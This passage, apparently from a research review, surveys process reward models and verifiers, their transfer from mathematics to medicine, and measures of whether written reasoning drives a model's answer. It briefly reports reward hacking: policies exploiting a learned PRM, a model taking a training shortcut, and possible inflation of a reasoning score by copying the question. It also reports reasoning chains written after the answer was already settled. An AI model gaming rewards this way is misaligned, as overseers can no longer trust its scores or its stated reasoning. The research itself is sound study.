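Relaxing the filter didn't help much either. Lee and colleagues tried a looser rule that raised the survival rate from 28% to 45.5% and cut the overall mismatch from 3.08 to 2.00. But accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, closing about a tenth of the gap to the generative ORM. Something else must account for most of that gap, plausibly the rule of stopping at the first error.

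### Would a better PRM win?

The PRMs learned from doubtful labels, which may have held them back. Lee and colleagues tested this by having a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, relabel the steps, which replaced about 60% of the labels. With the new labels, the discriminative PRM's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the discriminative ORM. This 1.2-point lead is small, but it suggests that the near-equal accuracy of the two depends on label quality. Labels reviewed by physicians or lawyers might widen the lead. The generative ORM was still well ahead, at 70.0%.

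The training method may also matter. The researchers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves a model's original weights unchanged. They expect training all the weights to give the same pattern. Doubling the size of the added matrices improved the PRMs by less than half a point, which is consistent with that expectation but doesn't confirm it. The researchers also didn't use reinforcement learning, a more serious omission because it can greatly improve a generative verifier's step judgments.

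A PRM also doesn't have to treat the first error as final. Lee and colleagues tried rating solutions by the average step score or the last one, both of which give an early mistake less influence than using the lowest score. Across the five policies, these methods averaged 64.1% and 64.5%, compared with 65.4% for the lowest score. But these PRMs had never trained on steps after an error, so their later scores were unlikely to reflect a recovery. A fair test would need labels for the steps that follow a mistake, including whether they repair it.

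Lee and colleagues recommend a discriminative PRM when solutions are short, labels are clean and verification has to be fast. For mixed subjects, long solutions or noisy labels, they recommend an ORM, preferably a generative one.

### Step judgments without step labels

Whole-answer labels take little work to collect, but they don't show which step went wrong. Two recent methods try to learn to locate the error using only one such label per solution.

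Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, introduce Learnable Credit Assignment (LCA). Their verifier estimates, for each $t$, the probability $p_t$ that the first $t$ steps contain an error. It then combines the estimates into one prediction for the whole solution:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

The most suspicious points get the largest weights, and a smaller $\alpha$ widens the gap. With estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and $\alpha = 0.2$, the combined prediction is 0.87, whereas a plain average would give 0.37. Training mostly raises the estimates that are already high if the solution is labelled wrong, and lowers all of them if it is labelled right.

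When the researchers used only the highest estimate, the verifier turned into an ORM. It scored every early step near zero and indicated errors only at the last step. The researchers spread some of the weight over the other steps to try to prevent this.

On VersaPRM's multi-subject solutions, LCA scored 46.0 F1 for first-error detection using one label per solution, which is 93% of the 49.5 scored by the same model trained on every step label. Neither verifier was good at recognising error-free solutions. LCA found the first error in 76% of flawed solutions but passed only 33% of error-free ones, and training on every step label raised these figures only to 77% and 36%.

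In this experiment, Jia, Fang and colleagues derived each solution's single label from its step labels rather than its final answer, marking the solution wrong if any step was wrong. The result is therefore a weaker test of outcome supervision, but perhaps more relevant to open-ended judgment, since a lawyer without an answer key could still read a memo and say whether it contains a mistake.

If solutions were labelled by their real final answers, some flawed ones would count as correct. The researchers simulated this in mathematics by replacing up to 20% of the correct training solutions with flawed ones still labelled correct. F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. LCA can therefore tolerate some solutions that reach the right answer by luck, although multiple-choice questions may produce more of them.

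Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, use a generative verifier instead. In their method, TIPS, the verifier writes a critique, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward of 1 if this prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. They expect training to reinforce critiques that judge the steps accurately, because those critiques should lead to correct predictions more often.

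In mathematics, this raised a 4B reasoning model's F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2 with only 3,200 labelled solutions, above every other trained process reward model in the comparison. The written critique was essential. A similar model gained 13.9 F1 points when it wrote critiques, but only 0.7 when it output labels without them.

Although the model became much better at finding errors, its choice of answers barely improved. When it picked the best of eight solutions to mathematics problems, its average accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. A test like Lee's, which scores verifiers only by the answers they pick, could therefore miss a large improvement in step judgments.

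Fan and colleagues also derive a condition for the method to work. Let $D$ be whether the final answer is right, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the critique and $R$ what the verifier has worked out before writing it. If the verifier's final prediction is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the information about the steps that the critique must contain. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before the critique, $H_b(P_e)$ reflects the verifier's remaining errors, and $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if all the step labels were known. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the verifier is wrong 10% of the time after reading the critique. If the step labels determine the answer, the critique must contain at least 0.53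 bits of information about them. If the labels leave a 10% chance of error, the minimum falls to 0.06 bits, and at 15% the bound no longer guarantees that the critique contains any information about the steps.

Legal arguments may often be in that position, because they can rest on several independent grounds or leave out something important. Fan and colleagues saw a similar effect in tasks where a model searches for information or uses other software tools. TIPS raised first-error detection accuracy on these tasks by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, depending on the model. They attribute the smaller gains to failures caused by missing actions or insufficient evidence, which don't always correspond to a visibly wrong step.

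Outcome training can also improve a model's verdicts on whole answers without improving its judgments of individual steps. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at predicting whether answers were right, while its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. The researchers think it had found a shortcut for telling good solutions from bad ones. A developer in law or medicine might not notice this without some independent step labels to test on.

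### DeepSeek's objections

The best-known case against PRMs concerns using them to train the policy rather than to choose among its solutions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1 mainly with rewards for correct final answers, and its 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among the approaches that were unsuccessful. DeepSeek gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. And a policy will learn to exploit a learned PRM, so the PRM needs retraining, which takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek accepted that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions, but found their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation.

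So far, researchers have defined a step only in practical terms. Lee and colleagues, like Zeng's team, start a new step at every blank line. This is convenient, but a paragraph of a legal opinion can contain several inferences or none.

TIPS and LCA address the complaint about labels better, since both learn to locate errors from one label per solution. They may also reduce the compute needed for retraining. Jia, Fang and colleagues suggest updating the verifier alongside the policy, because LCA needs no extra sampled continuations. They still consider exploitation an open problem, but cite later work in which it fell substantially when the policy's reward depended on its weakest step instead of the sum of its step scores. With a sum, a policy can offset a bad step by adding many easy ones.

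Updating the verifier in this way requires a steady supply of new solutions with reliable labels. In mathematics, a program can label solutions by checking their final answers. For legal advice or a treatment decision, an expert might have to read each new batch, and DeepSeek's objection about the cost of human labelling would apply again.

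## Does a model trained on checkable problems reason better where answers cannot be checked?

A verifier can only judge what a policy has already written, so if all 16 of a model's answers to a legal question are bad, even a perfect verifier can only pick the least bad one. Training the policy could achieve more, because a learned habit such as checking an assumption before relying on it would affect everything the model writes. Most experiments on this have used outcome rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about step-level feedback, but they do show how much training in one checkable subject changes a model's answers in others.

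### How rewards change a policy

Researchers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes text like the better solutions more likely. In a popular version called GRPO, the credit for solution $i$ depends on how its reward $R_i$ compares with the rewards of the other solutions to the same problem:

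$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}.$$

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions and two reach the right answer. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a credit of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

With outcome rewards, every word in a solution gets the same credit, so training encourages false steps in solutions that reach the right answer and discourages sound steps in solutions that don't. These mistakes tend to average out over many problems, as long as false steps usually lead to wrong answers.

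Step rewards can give different credit to different steps in the same solution. In the loan example, training could make the false three-year limit less likely without making the sound first step less likely.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce written solutions word by word, without any reward. The solutions often come from a stronger model.

### From mathematics to medicine and other subjects

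Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred better than models trained by imitation. But these models also differed in size, design and training data, so the team ran a controlled experiment.

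They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the correct final answer. Two others learned to imitate correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, one from solutions with long deliberation and the other from solutions without it. The table shows each copy's accuracy as a percentage.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long deliberation | Imitation, no long deliberation |
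|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| School competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Medical exam questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
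| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table, while both models trained by imitation got worse at programming, medicine and following instructions. But reinforcement learning added only 2.6 points in medicine, about a tenth of its average gain of 26 points across four mathematics tests. The medical test, HeadQA, is multiple-choice and has an answer key, and the experiment included nothing on law or ethics.

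Huan and colleagues summarise their results with a transferability index, which compares the average proportional gain elsewhere with the average proportional gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

Reinforcement learning has a transfer index of 79.6 on the four other reasoning tests, but most of that comes from the planning test, where the score rose by more than 500% from a very low start. Without that test, the index falls to about 15. All three copies of the model reached similar planning scores regardless of how they were trained, so the original model was probably failing to answer in the expected form.

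A model can also get a high index by improving little at mathematics, because the mathematical gain is in the denominator. The imitator without long deliberation got an index of 741.5 although it had become worse at programming and medicine, so the raw scores are a better guide.

### Learning more or forgetting less?

Reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come partly from changing the model less than imitation does. Huan and colleagues measured how far each copy's word-by-word predictions had moved from the original's, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. On mathematics problems, it was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after imitation without long deliberation. On instruction-following tasks, it was 0.019 and 0.283, respectively.

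One test prompt asked for a resignation email to a boss. In the email from the reinforcement-learning copy, 14 tokens (words or parts of words) ranked differently in the original model's predictions. In an imitator's email, 158 did, including many instances of "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively", a style of deliberation it had learned from math.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text, so it mostly changes how often the model writes things it could already write, whereas imitation pulls it towards another model's text. If this explains the difference, reinforcement learning with step rewards should also do little damage outside mathematics, because the model would still be learning from its own solutions. But a model could avoid that damage without learning to reason better about medicine. The 2.6-point gain could come from more careful reasoning or merely from answering exam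 questions more reliably. Huan and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their experiment can't show which.

It also does not show what a PRM would have added. *Math-Shepherd*'s step rewards had a 2.3-point advantage in mathematics. If only a tenth of that carried over to medicine, the gain would be about a quarter of a point, and an experiment would need a very large set of questions to detect it. Accuracy may be the wrong measure, however, since DeepMind's early experiment found a much larger difference in the quality of the reasoning steps than in the answers.

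### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

When a question has no answer key, readers often have only the model's written reasoning to judge its answer by. Outcome training does not directly reward the model for making that reasoning useful. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) develops two measures of how the written reasoning changes during such training.

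Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its chain of thought. The researchers cut the chain off after $k$ tokens, make the model answer at once and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to its eventual answer. They then compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the full chain of $T$ tokens, and average over all the cuts:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

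JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model reads the loan question and gives 90% probability to "too late to sue" before writing any steps. If that probability never changes, CIR is zero, however sensible the five steps look. If the probability stays at 20% for the first half of the chain and then jumps to 90%, CIR is about 0.14, using natural logarithms.

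Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could reach the answer from the chain. The researchers delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the model reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with several steps missing. Neither measure tests whether the steps are true, so a chain built on the wrong limitation period could score well on both.

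Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle that a program can mark. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 kinds, so on those the model had largely settled on its answer before it began to reason. Both measures improved reliably only on puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

On one puzzle, which involves rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. The researchers suspected that the model could solve such puzzles without reasoning, so they trained it again to answer immediately. The model that reasoned was on average 5 points less accurate than the one that didn't on puzzles where both measures had ended up low, and 18 points more accurate on the others.

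A low CIR isn't always a fault. A dermatologist may recognise shingles at a glance and write down the reasons afterwards, and those reasons can still be good. But if a colleague finds a mistake in them, that mistake may not have played any part in the diagnosis.

This is also a problem for step-level supervision. A PRM scores the written steps, so it can correct a policy's conclusions only if they depend on those steps. Where CIR is near zero, rewarding better steps might produce a more convincing explanation of the same answer. In law or ethics, that could be worse than no improvement, because readers would trust the answer more. Yu and colleagues tested only checkable problems, but the risk seems especially high for questions that a model can answer from memory, including many exam questions.

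### Supervising the reasoning directly

Yu and colleagues found two ways to prevent the decline. In one, they asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to solve eight kinds of puzzle with low scores on both measures, explaining each step as if teaching a student. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers, before its outcome training.

With only 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, compared with final values of about 0.05 and below 0.1 without examples. Final accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. This is a kind of process supervision because the model learns from the working, but it uses demonstrations instead of a verdict on each step.

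Yu and colleagues used a few dozen demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning, whereas Huan's experiment used imitation on tens of thousands of problems with no further training. That difference may explain why the first result seems to conflict with the damage that imitation did in the second. Yu and colleagues also measured the benefit on the same kinds of puzzle that they trained on, which wouldn't reveal a loss of other skills, such as writing an email.

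The other remedy needs no demonstrations. The researchers added SR or CIR to the reward for a correct answer:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

With $\alpha$ or $\beta$ set to 1, rewarding either measure generally improved the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A policy could inflate SR by copying the question into its reasoning chains, so the researchers also scored the chains after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained.

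Neither SR nor CIR requires a reference answer, so both could in principle be part of a reward for legal or ethical reasoning. They would encourage a model to state reasons that lead to its conclusion and to rely on them, but they wouldn't measure whether those reasons are good. Without an answer key, that part of the reward would have to come from something else, such as a rubric or a judge.

### Choosing between equally correct solutions

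Two solutions with the same right answer earn the same outcome reward, even if one is muddled. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, tried to distinguish such solutions by scoring each whole chain of thought. Their method doesn't use step labels, but it tests an idea behind step-level supervision, that differences in reasoning contain useful information that the answer doesn't.

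Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, without using the correct answers. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the most common answer was treated as correct. Solutions with that answer earned a reward of 1, adjusted up or down by as much as 0.05 according to an extra score. All other solutions earned −1.

One version of the extra score favoured solutions the model had written with high confidence. Another, UID-Conj, used entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next word. It favoured solutions in which entropy varied over the whole text but changed smoothly from one part to the next. A control version assigned random scores.

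| Training | AIME 2026 (training problems) | HMMT 2026 (mathematics) | MinervaMath | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.00% | 9.70% | 25.15% | 38.79% |
| Majority reward only | 30.67% | 7.27% | 25.51% | 38.59% |
| With random scores | 32.67% | 7.88% | 25.88% | 37.58% |
| With confidence scores | 34.00% | 10.91% | 25.74% | 39.49% |
| With entropy scores | 35.33% | 9.09% | 26.25% | 39.70% |

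Gwak and Ritter report that adding entropy scores to the majority reward raised the average by 2.08 points, but that average includes the problems the model trained on. On the other three tests the gain was 1.22 points, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 2.85, so it could be due to chance. The only test outside mathematics was GPQA-Diamond, where the gain was 1.1 points.

They also tested for transfer to less mathematical work. On CriticBench, where a model must classify a given solution as correct or incorrect, accuracy was 66.76% after training with the majority reward alone and 68.00% with either entropy scores or random scores. On LabBench2, a set of biology research tasks, entropy scores added 0.76 points, again within the range of chance.

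Random scores can help because of how GRPO calculates credit. If every solution to a problem agrees with the majority, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. Adding small random scores makes the rewards differ, and because GRPO divides by their standard deviation, a gap of 0.05 can have as much effect as a much larger one. The model then learns from problems it would otherwise have skipped, whether or not the scores mean anything. Studies that add a PRM's scores to an outcome reward need a similar control with random scores.

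The researchers got their best result by training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to older AIME problems, with more weight on solutions that had high entropy scores. Average accuracy on the same four tests, none of which the model had trained on this time, was 1.93 points higher than when all solutions had equal weight, with an interval from 0.44 to 3.44.

A language-model judge compared the correct solutions each score picked with correct solutions picked at random. The confidence score's picks won more often than they lost, by 13.2 percentage points, while the entropy score's picks lost more often than they won, by 7.7 points. Surprisingly, entropy scores still gave the better results in the imitation experiment. The judge may have been unreliable, and the researchers used different sets of solutions for judging and for training. If the finding holds up, it weakens the assumption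 that a model learns most from the reasoning an expert would grade most highly.

### Famous proofs and research judgment

The strongest models of 2026 provide less controlled evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If skill at checkable problems carried over fully to open-ended judgment, models like these should be excellent judges.

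*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one kind of judgment by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Ten researchers scored proposals written by a language model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

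The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also among the leading models at general tasks, scored near chance. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) repeated the test with newer models and found that two others scored near chance. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the differences between models mean little, though none of them came close to 77%.

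Human judgment was also less reliable than that figure suggests. Before the discussions, and without filtering for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time on proposals that answered the same question. The benchmark therefore covers the cases that experts find clearest, and measures agreement with those experts rather than whether the research would have succeeded.

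These scores can't show how mathematical training affected the models' judgment. Developers train leading models on code, conversation and much else, and TASTE includes no pair of models that differ only in their mathematical training. Huan's experiment made that comparison, but with a far weaker model. The version of Claude that found the Riemann proof may not be among the models tested on TASTE. When nearly every model scores at chance, a modest improvement from one generation to the next wouldn't show up in the scores.

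Some failures also came from not following the instructions. The rubric asked raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but Baig and colleagues found that models did so anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs with the same question. When the researchers hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Changing the order of the two proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points.

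Fable 5 also did better with more reasoning, scoring 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% at its maximum setting. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* argued that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the commenter noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

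Other tests of research judgment have mixed results. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models propose research based on the literature as it stood in 2025, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. The comparison measures resemblance to what researchers chose to do, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count against a model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met the employee standard at Epoch AI, a research organisation, on tasks from its own work. Those tasks require many skills besides judgment.

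Models did much better when they received the results of their choices. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of AI experiments while a separate coding agent ran them and reported back. Across eight tasks, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computation as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model that picks a poor experiment on TasteVal gets the result and can try another, whereas on TASTE it has only the text of two proposals, which is closer to the position of a lawyer advising on an untested claim.

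## How well does step-level supervision work in medicine?

Training on mathematics added only 2.6 points on medical questions in Huan's experiment. Several groups have instead collected step labels in medicine itself. Doctors can check many clinical steps against a patient's record, a textbook or a guideline, even when the final decision is a matter of judgment.

### Planting errors in clinical reasoning

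*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verifiers can find clinical errors. The researchers drew on seven sources, mostly exam questions and case reports, and kept only questions that a small language model got wrong at least half the time. The case reports came with reasoning by experts. For the other questions, language models wrote the reasoning, and the researchers kept it only if it reached the right answer.

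Language models then planted errors of 14 types in a copy of each chain. Some change a step's content, for example by altering a dose or inventing a test result, while others remove something, such as a check for allergies. A program compared the two versions to find which steps had changed. The test has 6,500 questions, each with a sound chain and a corrupted one, and 113,910 step labels. Across the whole dataset, corrupted chains average 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong.

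In one example, the right diagnosis is immature teratoma, a type of tumour. The corrupted chain contains a made-up result for AFP, a blood protein that helps doctors identify some tumours. Two later steps rely on this result, but the chain still reaches the right diagnosis. It would pass a check of its final answer, but a doctor who read it would believe that the patient had taken a test that the case never mentions.

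A team of 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the chains, and in nearly every case a second physician checked the first one's work. To measure agreement, the researchers had two physicians independently annotate the same 1,000 corrupted chains. They agreed on whether a step was wrong 84.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce, which here was about 50.5%:

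$$\kappa = \frac{0.847 - p_e}{1 - p_e} = 0.69.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Both physicians saw the same proposed labels and could simply accept them, so their independent agreement may be lower.

The benchmark also leaves out many disputed cases. A physician's correction counted only if at least two of three language models supported it, and the researchers dropped 1,600 of 14,981 questions because the models rejected the correction. This rule keeps one doctor's idiosyncrasies out of the labels, but removes cases where a doctor saw a problem that the models missed.

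The main measure, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores:

$$\text{PRMScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{err}} + \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{cor}}.$$

$F1_{\text{err}}$ combines the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags with the share of its flags that are right. $F1_{\text{cor}}$ does the same for correct steps. A verifier that passes every step scores 38.5 out of 100, so 38.5 is a better baseline than zero. QwQ-32B flagged 86% of the wrong steps but also 84% of the correct ones, so it scored 39.0.

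The researchers prompted 20 general and medical models to act as judges. The best was GPT-5.4, which newer OpenAI models have since superseded, with a score of 75.4. The researchers also trained a PRM on 6,870 further questions with errors planted in the same way. It scored 86.6, even though it was built on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. It found 75.7% of the wrong steps, accepted 95.2% of the correct steps in the corrupted chains and wrongly flagged an error in only 2% of the sound chains. This is good evidence of method transfer, at least for errors like those in the training data.

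### Is transfer really asymmetric?

Zheng and colleagues report that transfer works better from medicine to mathematics than from mathematics to medicine. The table shows some of the PRMs they tested. The ProcessBench column gives F1 for first-error detection in mathematics.

| Starting model | Subject of step labels | Wrong clinical steps found | Clinical PRMScore | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
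| Qwen2.5-Math (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | Mathematics | 31.7% | 62.7 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math (PRM800K labels) | Mathematics | 4.7% | 43.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (RLHFlow labels) | Mathematics | 5.5% | 42.5 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 75.7% | 86.6 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Medicine | 83.0% | 86.4 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medicine | 81.1% | 87.2 | 25.2 |

Of the three mathematics process reward models (PRMs) tested on clinical steps, the best missed more than two-thirds of the wrong steps, and the other two scored barely above a verifier that passes everything. The medical PRM built on Qwen3-8B scored 55.3 on ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark, although its training as a PRM included no mathematical step labels. It matched the PRM trained on PRM800K and beat six of the nine mathematics PRMs in the comparison.

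However, the Llama version did slightly better than the Qwen versions in medicine and much worse in mathematics. It scored 25.2 in mathematics, not far below the 28.6 of a mathematics PRM built on Llama, but Pisano and Navigli reached 46.9 by training the same Llama model on PRM800K. So Llama can learn to find mathematical errors, but it learned much less about them from medical labels than from good mathematical labels.

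Qwen3-8B could probably already find these errors. When Sun and colleagues used it as a judge without PRM training, it scored 59.3 on ProcessBench, slightly more than the medical PRM. Zheng and colleagues report only 10.8 for the untrained model, but they made it give a verdict on each step at once, in a format it had not learned. Changing only the prompt moved that score between 2.0 and 10.8. Some of the rise to 55.3 must therefore come from learning to give verdicts in this format.

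Medical training did more than teach the model a format or change how strict it was. On PRMBench, another test of mathematical reasoning, the researchers adjusted the untrained model to accept about 98% of correct steps, as the trained one did. The trained model found 24.7% of the errors, compared with about 8% for the untrained one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the effect of training a PRM, not the effect of using medical data to train it.

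The comparison between the two directions of transfer is also uneven. The medical PRM started from a general model that was already good at mathematics, while the best mathematics PRMs started from models specialised in mathematics, which probably know less medicine. A fairer test would train one copy of a general model on mathematical steps and another on the same number of medical steps, then test both copies on both subjects. Without such a test, the apparent asymmetry may be due more to the starting models than to the two kinds of label.

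### Which errors does a medical PRM miss?

The table shows how often the medical PRM flagged some of the 14 types of error. The examples illustrate each type.

| Type of error | Example | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Confusing milligrams with micrograms | 97.5% |
| Reasonable alternatives dismissed | Treating surgery as the only option when guidelines also support radiotherapy | 96.8% |
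| Invented information | Calling a kidney test normal when the case doesn't mention one | 86.4% |
| Too few diagnoses considered | Considering only a heart problem in a patient with sudden chest pain | 84.9% |
| Missing safety check | Recommending a high dose of an anti-inflammatory to a patient on warfarin | 68.8% |
| False or outdated medical claim | Relying on obsolete diagnostic criteria | 67.2% |
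| Missing prerequisite | Ordering a scan with contrast dye without considering kidney function | 53.4% |

These results mostly support the prediction that verifiers find omissions less often than false statements. The PRM failed to flag nearly half of the missing prerequisites and almost a third of the missing safety checks. But it found most cases where the reasoning considered too few diagnoses, which is also an omission, and it did no better on false medical claims than on missing safety checks. Detecting a false medical claim or a missing safety check requires medical knowledge that isn't in the text.

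A verifier can learn to notice omissions from training examples, though it also becomes a little stricter overall. Zheng and colleagues retrained the PRM without any chains that omitted a safety check, and compared it with a PRM trained on the same number of chains, some of which omitted one. Including these chains raised the share of missing safety checks found by 20 percentage points. The gain for missing prerequisites was 7 points. False alarms on sound chains rose by 1.6 and 1.3 points, respectively.

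More worryingly, when the researchers replaced each patient's case with an unrelated one and left the reasoning unchanged, the PRM gave the same verdict on 96.7% of steps. Even for missing safety checks, where the danger usually depends on the patient, 92.7% of its verdicts stayed the same. The PRM may be relying on patient details repeated in the reasoning. But if a case mentions a penicillin allergy and the reasoning doesn't, a PRM that largely ignores the case will miss the danger.

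The planted errors may also be recognisable from their wording. The researchers trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and showed it one step at a time, without the question or the rest of the chain. It rated a wrong step as more suspicious than a correct one about 75% of the time. For instance, reasoning that dismisses every alternative may be detectable because it sounds too certain.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may differ from natural ones, and suggest testing on real model errors marked by physicians. MR-Ben contains natural errors, and none of the PRMs that Pisano and Navigli tested on its medical questions scored above 35.5. Those PRMs had no medical training, so we can't attribute the gap to the type of error alone.

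### What did the physicians add?

To measure the value of expert review, the researchers trained the same model on the labels from before the physicians reviewed them.

| Training labels | Wrong steps found | Sound chains with a false alarm | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before physician review | 70.1% | 5.6% | 84.8 |
| After physician review | 76.7% | 2.1% | 86.5 |

These figures are averages over three training runs. The drop in false alarms matters most in practice, since doctors soon ignore a system that often raises them. But the unreviewed labels already produced a good PRM, and review made no reliable difference to how often the PRM located the first error. Some of the gain may also come from the training labels matching the test labels, which went through the same review.

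The physicians faulted the original reasoning, which was supposed to be sound, in 12.2% of records. Surprisingly, they faulted reasoning written by experts more often (17.7%) than reasoning written by language models (5.3%), although the researchers had kept only model reasoning that reached the right answer.

Finding more errors did little to improve the choice of answers. Three language models each wrote 64 solutions to questions from two medical exam collections. Weighting votes by the PRM's scores improved on majority voting by 0.2 to 1.1 points, and only the largest of the six gains was statistically significant. Best-of-N did worse than majority voting in five of the six cases. This last result is discouraging for open-ended medical advice, where voting isn't possible.

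### Giving the verifier something to read

A verifier that lacks medical knowledge could look it up. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) retrieves clinical guidelines and medical literature and judges each step against them, so a step's label depends on whether the evidence supports it. *Math-Shepherd* instead counts how many continuations from a step succeed, which can undervalue a sound early step because the model later goes wrong.

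Yun and colleagues tested their verifier on five sets of medical questions and two open-ended diagnosis tasks, and reported improvements of up to 13.5% over the base model. Combined with Meerkat, a medical language model, the verifier scored above 80% on MedQA. They describe this as a first for a model with 8 billion parameters.

The released version did much worse at judging individual steps in *MedPRMBench*. It found 83.8% of the wrong steps but accepted only 39.9% of the correct ones, for a PRMScore of 56.1. Zheng and colleagues don't mention giving it any retrieved documents, so it may have lacked the evidence it was designed to use. A verifier that rejects most correct steps can still help choose exam answers if it scores better solutions higher overall.

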